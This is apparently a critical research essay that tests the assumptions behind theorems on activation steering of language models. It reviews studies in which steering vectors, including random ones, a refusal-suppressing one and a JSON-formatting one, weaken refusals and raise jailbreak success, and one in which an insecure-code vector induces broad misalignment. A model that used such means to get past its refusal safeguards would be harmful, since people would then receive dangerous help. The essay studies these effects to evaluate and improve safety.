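Adding the two inequalities gives $\sum_S s_i \ge \sum_T s_i$, so the gap between the averages cannot be negative for any steering vector at the coefficient that produced the lists. If a random vector pushed "banana" to the top of the list, the procedure would label "banana" a good answer and record a gap.

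The check is only partly circular. The inequality fixes the sign of the gap at one coefficient but not its size, and the models' behaviour did change in the intended direction. A fairer check would have people label the tokens before anyone steered the model, and compare the gap with the gaps produced by random vectors of the same length.

Wolf and colleagues' curve fit gives a higher $\Delta\lambda$ (0.5 to 3) than this estimate. They attribute the difference to the range of coefficients, because their line has to stay beneath the curve everywhere, while most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrower range where the groups separate faster. That is plausible, but the averaging may also contribute, because it weights very improbable tokens as heavily as the most likely ones, although behaviour depends mostly on the most likely few. Neither estimate is the $\Delta\lambda$ in the theorem,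 because neither method involves searching for the worst pair.

### Separators are cheap in high dimensions

A common argument for linear separability is that a linear classifier, trained on hidden representations, divides the examples perfectly. With few examples this proves very little. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a hyperplane can divide $N$ points in $d$ dimensions into two labelled groups. If the points have no special alignment, the number is

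$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k},$$

out of $2^N$ possible labellings. For three points in a plane the formula gives all 8. For the four corners of a square it gives 14 of 16, and the two exceptions are the labellings that put opposite corners in the same group.

When $N$ is at most $d+1$, the formula counts every labelling as separable. Wolf and colleagues built each steering vector from 128 pairs of prompts, or 256 points, and a hidden representation in Llama 2 13B has 5,120 numbers. A hyperplane can almost always separate 256 points in 5,120 dimensions, even if the labels are random, because it has 5,121 adjustable numbers and the points impose only 256 conditions. The chance of separating randomly labelled points would fall to one half only at 10,242 points.

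Testing separability only along the steering direction is still a weak check if it uses the same prompts that produced the vector. Suppose the 256 representations are pure noise, with every coordinate independent, and we split them arbitrarily into two groups of 128 and subtract one group's average from the other's. Each point contributed to its own group's average, so it leans slightly towards that average in every coordinate, and these leanings add up over 5,120 coordinates. Along the resulting vector, the two group centres are about $\sqrt{2\times 5120/128}\approx 8.9$ standard deviations apart, and the groups almost certainly don't overlap. Fresh noise split into two groups would show no gap along the same vector. Real representations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so this spurious separation is weaker in practice, but it doesn't disappear.

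Cover's result implies the opposite for tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a random division of them into good and bad almost certainly has no linear separator, whereas any division of 80 tokens almost certainly has one. Checking two top-40 lists therefore doesn't test the hard part of the assumption, which is that the whole vocabulary is separable.

### A check that could fail

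We can test Assumption 2 directly by running a query with and without steering and subtracting the unsteered scores from the steered ones. The change in token $i$'s score is $u_i\cdot\delta$, which is the quantity in Assumption 2 multiplied by the length of the shift. If the smallest change among the good tokens is less than the largest change among the bad ones, the assumption is false for that query. Measuring these changes takes little effort, and most of the work is in labelling the tokens as good or bad.

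The queries should be held out, meaning they played no part in building the vector. A shuffled-label control is also worth running, which means repeating the whole test with a second vector built from the same training prompts with their labels shuffled. In the noise example, both vectors would show a gap of about 8.9 standard deviations on the training prompts and roughly zero on new ones. A vector that captures something real should show a larger gap on new prompts than the shuffled-label vector does.

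Finally, the check should report the worst result as well as the average. Even this has limits, because the smallest margin among all queries may be smaller than the smallest margin in the sample, but never larger. If 1,000 randomly chosen queries produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of queries of that kind would fail. This statistical estimate is useful, but it does not establish the premise of Theorem 1, and an attacker will not choose queries at random.

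### When a few tokens are on the wrong side

A strict minimum over a whole vocabulary will probably fail somewhere, and Wolf and colleagues have a relaxed version, Theorem 3, for that case. It allows some stray tokens, which are misaligned tokens that violate the margin. Two numbers limit them. Their total probability before steering is less than $\eta$ times that of the aligned tokens, and none of them is more than $M$ ahead of any aligned token along the steering direction. (The paper writes $\delta$ for $\eta$, but $\delta$ already stands for the shift here.) The printed result is

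$$B \ge \tanh(\Delta\lambda\, r_e + \operatorname{arctanh}B_0) - \epsilon \qquad\text{for}\qquad r_e < \frac{\ln(\epsilon/2\eta)}{M\lambda}.$$

The coefficient has a maximum because steering also amplifies the stray tokens. Their weight relative to the aligned tokens can grow by a factor of $e^{M\lambda r_e}$, so the proof subtracts $2\eta e^{M\lambda r_e}$ from the lower bound. The limit on $r_e$ keeps the subtracted term below $\epsilon$.

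With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$, $M\lambda = 1$, $\Delta\lambda = 0.3$ and a starting behaviour of −0.5, the limit on the coefficient is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, and the theorem as printed guarantees a behaviour of about 0.45 there. But it has the same misprint as Theorem 1, and its proof ends with $\Delta\lambda/2$ rather than $\Delta\lambda$. With that correction, the guarantee is about −0.06, so the model might still misbehave more often than not.

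Choosing a different $\epsilon$ does not make the guarantee useful. With the other constants fixed, the best floor at any coefficient is about −0.05, near a coefficient of 4.3. A guarantee of 0.98 would require a coefficient of about 21, and the strays would have to start with no more than about three trillionths of the aligned tokens' probability. Wolf and colleagues argue correctly that $\eta$ can realistically be very small, because models concentrate their probability on a few tokens, but strong steering requires $\eta$ to be practically zero. In the six-answer example, the bad answer at 1 starts with 44% of the probability, so Theorem 3 guarantees nothing useful.

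### What independent tests found

Assumption 2 is easy to test on a question with two possible answers, because it requires steering to raise the score of the intended answer relative to the other. If steering lowers that relative score, the assumption fails for that query and vector.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's traits and opinions. They measured the difference between the two answers' scores at seven steering strengths and used the slope of that difference to judge how well steering worked. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that steering shifted the scores away from the intended answer.

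These tests are hard because the researchers randomised which letter carried the intended answer, so the later layers have to turn one fixed vector into a push towards "A" on some questions and towards "B" on others. They do this imperfectly, and many vectors worked better when the intended answer was a particular letter, even though the training data was balanced. Words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", keep the same meaning from one harmful request to the next, so Assumption 2 may hold more often for refusals than these results suggest.

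A behaviour's steerability correlated at 0.77 between the two models, which suggests that the difficulty lies mostly in the behaviour or its dataset. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a geometric cause. Braun built steering vectors for 36 behaviour datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 training pairs each, and tested them on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

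Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours would steer well. The first was how closely the differences between paired prompts agreed in direction. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so it is short when they conflict and partly cancel. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the easiest behaviours and more than four times as long for the hardest. The second measurement was how well the two groups separated along the steering vector. Braun notes that both findings are correlations. Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Seven styles of prompt produced vectors pointing in different directions (with cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction), and each style still moved 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way.

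Braun also found that, for behaviours where steering worked badly, the groups overlapped along the steering vector, yet two standard linear classifiers divided them with little or no overlap. This is little evidence that a better steering direction exists, because Braun fitted and plotted the classifiers on the same 1,000 points, and Llama 2 7B's hidden representations have 4,096 dimensions. By Cover's result, the points would almost certainly have been linearly separable even with shuffled labels.

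*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows more directly that a separator is not enough for steering to work. On Gemma 2 2B, a trained linear classifier was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. The logit lens, a measure that needs no training, did predict success. It multiplies an intermediate hidden representation by the unembedding matrix, as though the representation came from the last layer, and checks whether the right answer gets the highest score. Across 24 two-way concepts and five models, its best accuracy at any layer correlated with the effect of steering at 0.86 to 0.91.

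Some of that correlation comes from concepts with near-zero accuracy, which also had near-zero effects. Among concepts above 10% accuracy, the correlation was only about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, though it was 0.84 or more on three others. Odd and even numbers were an exception. The lens was right 27% of the time, but steering barely worked because the steering direction ranked the target token "odd" only 13,440th in the vocabulary. These results support stating Assumption 2 in terms of the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix rather than the separability of prompts, and they show that a successful classifier is only weak evidence that the assumption holds.

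### One refusal direction or several

Early work suggested that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusing to help with crimes, declining requests beyond the model's abilities, and asking for missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

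However, steering along any of these directions had much the same effect. On 200 test prompts, half harmful and half benign, stronger steering increased refusals of both kinds of prompt together, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction, by contrast, nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

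*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports several directions that influence refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Removing one barely changes how strongly the model represents another. Directions found later in the search influenced refusal less, either because the model has only a few such directions or because each new one was harder to find.

Theorem 1 allows for several directions because it needs only the one in use to separate the tokens. However, a direction that works on harmful prompts can fail on benign ones. Refusing is the aligned answer to a request for a bomb recipe but the misaligned answer to a request for a bread recipe, so a vector that favours refusal words on both satisfies Assumption 2 on the first request and violates it on the second. A team that checks only harmful prompts will find good margins and miss the violation.

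### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure is the reverse of steering. It removes a concept, such as a person's gender, from hidden representations so that nothing downstream can use it. Researchers have proved that if two groups have exactly the same average representation, no linear predictor can tell them apart better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, such as cross-entropy. They call this linear guardedness. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method from 2023, achieves it while changing the representations as little as possible.

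The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average representation. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the varying outputs with that average cannot increase the error. The two groups have the same average representation, so the same constant replaces the outputs for both.

The theorem does not limit nonlinear classifiers. In the XOR pattern, one group contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the theorem applies, but multiplying the two coordinates gives +1 for the first group and −1 for the second, which classifies all four points correctly. Even a straight line can put three of the four points on the correct side, so "no better than guessing" does not mean 50% accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only convex measures of error, because accuracy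 is not one.

Later methods try to protect against nonlinear classifiers too. Kernel methods, a popular approach, map the representations into a richer space and erase the concept linearly there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that this in general protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space. In the paper's tests on short professional biographies, a nonlinear classifier could still extract gender after earlier nonlinear methods had supposedly erased it.

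Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the concept. For suitable kernels, this measure is zero only if the two are independent, and then no classifier could recover the concept. But the measure is estimated from a finite sample, under the assumption that any dependence is smooth, and training may not reduce it to zero. The evidence for a particular trained network is therefore that the classifiers the researchers tried did not recover the concept. Stronger erasure also makes the representation less useful, although they report that Obliviator preserved more usefulness than earlier methods at every level of erasure.

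A full guarantee is possible under a different assumption, that the representations take finitely many values with known probabilities. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a method that provably erases a concept in this case, but notes that the probabilities may be hard to estimate from little data. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem as still largely open.

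If a company erases a dangerous concept at layer 20 and a linear classifier can no longer detect it there, later layers may still be able to reconstruct it, because together they compute a nonlinear function.

### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Tan and colleagues list the lack of larger models as a limitation. Billa compared five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 but levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so the trend is hard to extrapolate in either direction.

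*Steering off Course* (2025) covers 36 models of up to 70 billion parameters. It studies function vectors and task vectors, which encode a task the model has inferred from examples rather than a safety behaviour. It searches all the layers and takes the best score across several settings. This is a reasonable way to find out whether steering can work, but it cannot establish a worst-case margin.

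Billa cites an Anthropic study that found linear directions for 171 emotion concepts in the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports that steering along them changed the model's behaviour. That is good evidence that useful directions exist in a much more capable model. It does not show that every aligned token is ahead of every misaligned one, which none of these steering studies measured at any model size. The two-run check would work on large models as well as small ones, but it requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer of a closed model can run it or allow others to.

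## Checking that side effects behave like random noise

Theorem 2, the upper bound on helpfulness, relies on Assumption 3, that steering randomly shifts the scores of the most likely answers to questions unrelated to the steered behaviour. For example, if a company steers a model away from racism, the score shifts on contract law questions should favour neither right nor wrong answers. But steering can affect more than accuracy. A vector that makes a model friendlier could also make it more willing to explain how to forge a passport.

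### What the assumption requires

Under Assumption 3, the score shifts of the most likely tokens share one distribution, so among ten tokens the correct one should gain the least on about 10% of questions. Anyone who can read the model's scores can test this by ranking the ten tokens on each question by how much steering raised their scores, and recording the correct token's rank. Over 100 questions on one topic, the correct token should come last about 10 times, give or take 3. If it comes last 25 times, the assumption is almost certainly false for that topic and vector. Some failures are likely, because a competent model usually gives the correct token the highest score before steering, and steering that reduces the model's confidence will lower its top-scoring token more often than chance would.

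### The pooled histograms

Wolf and colleagues ran a looser check on Llama 2 13B and its chat version. For each question in a few MMLU subjects, they took the ten tokens that were most probable without steering and measured how much steering changed each one's score relative to the correct token's. They pooled these changes across all the questions and drew a histogram for each steering coefficient. The histograms were roughly normal, and their standard deviation grew in proportion to the coefficient, by about 0.5 per unit for the chat model and 0.1 to 0.2 for the base model.

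The growth rate is useful because it gives an estimate of $\lambda\sigma$ for the ceiling. The bell shape is weaker evidence than it looks. Assumption 3 doesn't require a normal distribution, and each change is a sum of 5,120 small products. Such sums tend to look normal whether or not they are biased toward the right answer.

Pooling can also hide a bias. Suppose steering raises wrong answers relative to right ones by an average of half a point in law and lowers them by the same amount in medicine, with a standard deviation of one point in both. The pooled histogram has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.12, and it looks like a normal curve. But steering raises a wrong answer relative to the right one 69% of the time in law and 31% of the time in medicine. A separate histogram for each subject and each vector would reveal this.

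Averaging side effects across models can be just as misleading. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models to hallucinate less and measured, among other things, how often they agreed with left-leaning opinions. Gemma 2 2B moved left and Llama 3.1 8B moved right, and across models the shifts ranged from 28 points left to 25 points right. Those two extremes average to 1.5 points left. Siu and colleagues summarise side effects with the root mean square (square the changes, average them, take the square root), which gives about 26.5 for the same two shifts because opposite changes don't cancel.

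### Reversing the vector

Random noise does the same average damage whichever way a vector points, while a bias changes sign when the vector does. An evaluator can therefore separate noise from bias by testing both signs. If accuracy changes by $\Delta_+$ at some coefficient and by $\Delta_-$ at its negative, then

$$\text{directional part} = \frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{2}, \qquad \text{common part} = \frac{\Delta_+ + \Delta_-}{2}.$$

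For weak steering, Assumption 3 implies that the directional part is close to zero over many questions.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports MMLU accuracy for both signs, so we can apply the formula to its results. Of the two vectors below, one encourages opposition to LGBTQ rights and the other encourages a model to describe itself as a self-aware AI.

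| Model and vector | Accuracy at −1.5 | At 0 | At +1.5 | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, anti-LGBTQ | 52.1 | 59.6 | 52.3 | +0.1 | −7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, self-awareness | 58.4 | 46.1 | 42.9 | −7.8 | +4.6 |

Steering Llama in either direction lowers accuracy by about 7 points, which is what random noise would produce. Steering Qwen raises accuracy by 12 points with one sign of the vector and lowers it by 3 with the other, which doesn't fit random noise. However, the unsteered Qwen 7B scored 20 points below the smaller Qwen 3B on the same test, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected format. The vector may therefore have changed the model's formatting rather than its knowledge.

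In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues also reversed vectors, as part of an evaluation suite released that October. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on off-target tests, and reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains. They take this as a sign that the model's concepts are entangled, because a generic effect of small disturbances would not depend on direction. Wolf and colleagues also noted that code-generation scores fell unevenly on the two sides of zero steering. The ceiling in Theorem 2 is the same on both sides because it depends only on $r_e^2$, so the unevenness may be a directional effect.

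### Overlap with the refusal direction

Benchmarks can reveal a bias only on the topics they cover. A geometric check can supplement them by computing the cosine between the steering vector and a direction that matters for safety, such as one that controls refusals, and comparing it with the cosine that chance would produce.

For a random vector in $d$ dimensions, the cosine with any fixed direction averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If we rotate the axes so that the fixed direction becomes the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. With 5,120 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.014, and a cosine of 0.1 is about seven standard deviations from zero.

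This baseline is somewhat too strict. Hidden representations vary mostly along far fewer than $d$ directions, so two vectors computed from the same model for unrelated purposes tend to overlap more than two random ones. A vector built from real prompts with shuffled labels is a fairer comparison, and Yang and colleagues include such a control in their suite.

Li and colleagues studied overlap with refusal most thoroughly. They built nine steering vectors for each of six chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, and Qwen 2.5 at 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The vectors encouraged traits such as sycophancy, openness or a survival instinct, and none targeted refusals. The researchers then gave the steered models the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, as written and in two simple attack wordings (A and B below). Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

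Steering raised the attack success rate, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer, by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. When requests had no attack wording, the changes were mostly under 15 points. The effects were hard to predict from the names of the traits. Sycophancy vectors generally made models easier to exploit, as one might guess, but vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights or for coordinating with other AIs made them harder to exploit.

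The cosine predicted the effects much better. For each vector, Li and colleagues computed how fast the success rate rose with the steering coefficient, and regressed this on the vector's cosine with the refusal direction. With attack A, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variance in five of the six models. Vectors pointing away from refusal raised the success rate, and vectors pointing towards refusal lowered it. In Qwen 3B, the cosine explained only 2% of the variance with attack A, although it did predict the effects with attack B and without an attack.

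Each regression has only nine points, but correlations of −0.92 to −0.95 would be very unlikely by chance. A bigger weakness is that Li and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, so their results don't separate the effect of these directions from the effect of disturbing the model at all. However, reversing the vectors roughly reversed the changes in success rate, which general damage to the model would not do.

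Most of this would not have shown up on knowledge tests. In Qwen 14B, the vectors changed attack A's success rate by 20.6 points on average, but MMLU accuracy changed by at most 3.2 points with the three vectors the researchers checked. Gemma's MMLU accuracy didn't change, but it was 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. In the Qwen models, the vector against LGBTQ rights lowered the success rate but also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

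### Random vectors are not harmless

Random vectors of equal length show how much damage any push of that size would do. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found that the damage can be considerable. They tested 1,000 random directions on each of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, again with the requests in JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models complied with none of them. Random steering raised harmful compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. (The first version of the paper gave 2% to 27%.)

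On Llama 3.1 8B, at a strength that reduced MMLU accuracy by less than 1%, random vectors produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time. The rate was 13% for requests about fraud and 0.1% for requests about economic harm. The automated judge had instructions to count incoherent answers as safe, so these are not just garbled outputs. People who checked 100 of the answers it had flagged agreed with it on 94.

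Unbiased noise can have this effect. Suppose a model refuses whenever its score for refusing exceeds its score for complying, and the gap is 4 points. Steering adds random noise to the gap, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Half the time the noise widens the gap, and the model still refuses. About 2% of the time it reverses the gap, and the model complies. With a standard deviation of 3, this happens 9% of the time. If a model never complies without steering, noise can only raise its compliance rate. On an exam, noise turns some wrong answers into right ones as well as the reverse, so the total score changes much less.

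None of this refutes Theorem 2, which concerns knowledge questions. Assumption 3 could hold on every exam question while steering made the model unsafe, because the theorem leaves out side effects on refusals. Extending the theorem to harmful requests, with refusal as the correct answer, would not help much, because it would give an upper bound on the refusal rate and a safety guarantee requires a lower bound. If the model refuses 99.9% of the time without steering, then with the constants from the earlier worked example, the upper bound at a coefficient of 2.5 is also about 99.9%, and the true rate could be anywhere below that.

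### Vectors built for ordinary purposes

Few companies would deploy a random vector, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested directions that people use for legitimate control. These came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden representations down into a large set of directions, called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Of 1,000 features tested on Llama 3.1 8B, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one request. The most harmful feature, whose label concerned modal verbs such as "might" and "could", produced harmful answers to 35 of the 100 requests.

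The cosine check would have missed these features. Korznikov and colleagues list seven of the most harmful, and the largest cosine between any of them and the refusal direction is 0.024. Cosines between random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.016. So a small cosine doesn't show that a vector is safe, though a large one is a good reason for concern.

Testing on a handful of harmful requests isn't enough to show that a vector is safe either. If a vector has the average failure rate of 4.6% and its failures are independent, it has a 39% chance of getting through 20 requests without a failure. Failures on one category of request also didn't predict failures on the others well.

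In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered models as a developer might to make a product more useful. They used only harmless instructions to make one vector that reduces needless refusals, and they made another that gets models to answer in JSON, a standard data format. They then gave three steered models 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, without adding any attack wording.

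The vector against refusals cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but it raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 2% to 38.5%. The harm far outweighs the benefit, but it isn't quite a side effect, since the developer built the vector to suppress refusals. The JSON vector is better evidence of side effects, because formatting has no obvious connection with safety. On Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, and harmful answers rose from 0% to 11.5%.

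Xiong and colleagues trace the problem to the start of the answer. Steering changed the next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens, where a model starts either to apologize or to comply. An answer that opens with a curly bracket skips the apology, and the model tends to continue the way it began. This mechanism is a plausible explanation for the JSON vector's effect and has little to do with random noise.

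A vector derived from narrow training can also have broad effects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 27B to write insecure code and computed the average difference between its hidden representations before and after this training. Adding this difference to the original model raised the rate of harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, including financial advice and disinformation. Nobody would deploy this vector by accident, but its off-target effects clearly push in one direction, which Assumption 3 rules out for knowledge questions.

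### Side effects beyond refusal

Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods on 18 datasets. They steered each model on refusal, hallucination or bias and measured the effects on other behaviours. Average side effects on reasoning were below 2 points in every case. Social behaviour (such as sycophancy or prolonging conversations unnecessarily) and moral and political judgement changed by more than 10 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by about 5 on the other two models. A team that tested only reasoning would have concluded that steering had almost no side effects.

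The refusal steering in this study deliberately removed refusals, which a careful developer would not typically do. The steering against hallucination is closer to ordinary use. On Llama 3.1 8B, it left the model partly jailbroken and more openly biased, even with the vector applied only to selected prompts.

Yang and colleagues measured eleven kinds of side effect for 23 control methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Any steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did also caused more side effects in total.

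That total is the plain average of eleven changes, so improvements can offset harms. If jailbreaks became 50 points more successful while the other ten measures each improved by 5 points, the total would be zero. The root mean square in *SteeringSafety* avoids this cancellation, but it doesn't distinguish improvement from harm. Looking at each measure separately is better for a safety decision.

### Model size

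The study by Li and colleagues includes four Qwen models, so we can compare sizes within one family. The table gives the regression slopes, in points of attack success per unit of steering coefficient per unit of cosine. A slope of −181 means a vector with a cosine of −0.1 should add about 18 points more per unit of coefficient than a vector with a cosine of 0.

| Model | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
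|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −22 | not significant | −32 |
| Qwen 7B | −27 | −125 | −66 |
| Qwen 14B | −20 | −181 | −154 |
| Qwen 32B | −29 | −193 | −242 |

The slope gets steeper as the model grows with either attack wording, but shows no clear trend without one. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are significantly more sensitive to overlap, citing slopes of −37 for Llama 7B and −193 for Qwen 32B. That comparison mixes model families, and family matters a great deal even at a fixed size, since the slopes for the three 7B models range from −37 to −125. The steering vectors are also raw average differences, so their lengths can vary between models, and a longer vector gives a steeper slope at the same cosine. The trend within Qwen is suggestive, but it could partly reflect longer vectors.

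Other studies found little change with model size. Siu and colleagues saw similar patterns of side effects in the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. In the suite by Yang and colleagues, the method with the strongest headline results had an average side effect of 0.11 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B model, on a scale where 1 is the full range of each measure. Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors weakened refusals in a 70B model too. Wolf and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet that found similar trends in alignment and helpfulness. These results give no reason to expect the side effects to disappear with scale, though larger models may not be more fragile.

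### Removing the overlap

A defender of steering can reply that if overlap with refusal causes the damage, engineers can measure it and remove it. The calculation takes one line. With $\hat r$ as the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

$$v_\perp = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r,$$

which is perpendicular to $\hat r$ and otherwise unchanged. If the original cosine was 0.3, the corrected vector keeps 95% of its length, so it may still have most of its intended effect.

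Li and colleagues tried this on all their vectors. The average change in attack success shrank by 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen 3B. In Qwen 14B with attack A, for example, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Removing the overlap helped, which shows that it causes some of the damage, but about four fifths remained.

The cosine explains 85% of the variance, yet removing the overlap prevents only a fifth of the harm. These results are compatible because the 85% measures how well the cosine predicts differences among nine vectors, not how much of the harm comes from that one direction. Li and colleagues suggest that a vector pointing away from the main refusal direction may also point away from other directions that influence refusal, which the correction leaves alone. They add that later layers may rebuild the component that the correction removed.

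Other remedies work better in some settings. Xiong and colleagues added harmful prompts to the data they used to compute their vector. In preliminary tests, the new vector weakened safety less than the original and still reduced needless refusals. Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering, in which the software adds the vector only when a prompt's hidden representation resembles those of the prompts it is meant for. For steering on refusal, this kept the full effect and reduced side effects to about the level of much weaker steering. It worked poorly for steering on bias because the prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary ones, so the software added the vector when it shouldn't have.

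Siu and colleagues also rejected any steering setting that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. But a setting could pass the filter and still weaken refusals, since Xiong and colleagues found that steering disturbed the opening tokens most on harmful prompts, which the filter doesn't test. The filter needs to include harmful prompts too, and the final test has to be how often the steered model complies with them.

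## Checking local linearity

Both steering theorems assume that the final hidden representation moves a distance proportional to the steering coefficient, $|\delta| = \lambda|r_e|$ (Assumption 1). Wolf and colleagues assume this only for small coefficients, so checking it requires finding out how small they must be and whether the coefficients people use are that small.

### A straight line and its error

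A language model is a long chain of nonlinear steps, so it is not obvious that its output should ever respond in proportion to anything. The usual reason is Taylor's theorem. Close to a point, a smooth function is nearly a straight line:

$$f(r) = f(0) + f'(0)\,r + \text{remainder}, \qquad |\text{remainder}| \le \tfrac12 M r^2,$$

where $M$ is the largest size of the second derivative between 0 and $r$, a measure of how sharply the function bends.

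The function $f(r) = r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ has slope 1 at zero, so the straight-line prediction is $r$. At $r = 0.1$ the true value is 0.0995, and the prediction is off by half a percent. The prediction is 12% too high at 0.5 and 41% too high at 1, and at 3 it is more than three times the true value of 0.95. The bound on the error is correct throughout, since $M$ is at most 0.86. But at $r = 3$ the bound is vacuous, because it allows an error of 3.9 for a function that never exceeds 1.

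For a steered model, the same expansion is $\delta(r_e) = r_e\,g + \text{remainder}$, where the vector $g$ gives the initial rate of change of each coordinate of the final representation. The constant $\lambda$ is the length of $g$. The remainder is at most a fraction $Mr_e/2\lambda$ of the predicted shift, so an error below 10% is guaranteed only for coefficients below $0.2\lambda/M$. In practice, engineers don't have a value of $M$ for a language model.

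Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, write out this bound for a hidden layer, replacing $M$ with a sum of the curvatures of all the layer's coordinates. They use it to turn changes in a model's weights into steering vectors. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, which also derives steering from weight changes, concludes that edits must stay small because the neglected terms grow with the square of the edit.

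*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) tries to measure the curvature. It computes Jacobians, the tables of derivatives that describe how one layer's output responds to its input, for 50 prompts in Gemma 2 2B. If a layer were exactly linear, all its Jacobians would be identical. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of their dominant directions reached about 0.8 in early and late layers. In the middle layers it was around 0.5, even for prompts on one topic. The paper also estimates each layer's remainder constant from sampled runs, and the resulting error bound held at every layer in ten test runs.

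This is fair evidence that linear models of single layers are useful, and their steering method worked well, but it does not provide the $M$ that a guarantee needs. The largest curvature in a sample can underestimate the true maximum but never overestimate it, as Skifstad and colleagues recognise when they point to methods for a probabilistic overestimate. Similar Jacobians at the representations that ordinary prompts produce also don't show how the model behaves after strong steering has moved its representations elsewhere.

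### Size and direction

Assumption 1 concerns only the length of the shift. Assumption 2, the margin, also needs its direction to keep favouring aligned tokens at whatever coefficient the company uses. Taylor's theorem delivers both near zero, where the shift is approximately $r_e g$ and therefore always points along $g$. Further out the two can separate. Suppose the shift in a two-dimensional model is

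$$\delta(r_e) = (r_e\cos r_e,\ r_e\sin r_e).$$

The shift's length is exactly $r_e$, so Assumption 1 holds at every coefficient, with $\lambda = 1$. But the shift changes direction as the coefficient increases, and at 3.14 it points opposite to its original direction, so a vector that made refusals more likely at 0.5 would make compliance more likely at 3.

Wolf and colleagues applied their racism vectors to both versions of Llama 2 13B, on the same three MMLU subjects as in their helpfulness test, and measured the average size of the change. For small coefficients, it grew almost linearly with the coefficient.

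They plotted the change in the scores, $|U\delta|$, rather than $|\delta|$. They argue that this is enough because multiplying by $U$ is linear, but the argument works only if the direction of $\delta$ is fixed. Suppose $U$ doubles vectors along one axis and leaves those along another unchanged. If a shift of length 1 turns from the second axis to the first, $|U\delta|$ grows from 1 to 2 while $|\delta|$ stays at 1.

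This matters little for the two theorems, because they use $\lambda$ only in the products $\Delta\lambda$ and $\lambda\sigma$, which are changes in scores. It does affect how to read the fitted slopes of 40 to 60, which the paper reports as estimates of $\lambda$. Each slope is the Euclidean norm of 32,000 score changes per unit of the coefficient, which amounts to a typical change of only 0.22 to 0.34 per token. Multiplying the slopes by a separate estimate of $\Delta$ would give a meaningless result.

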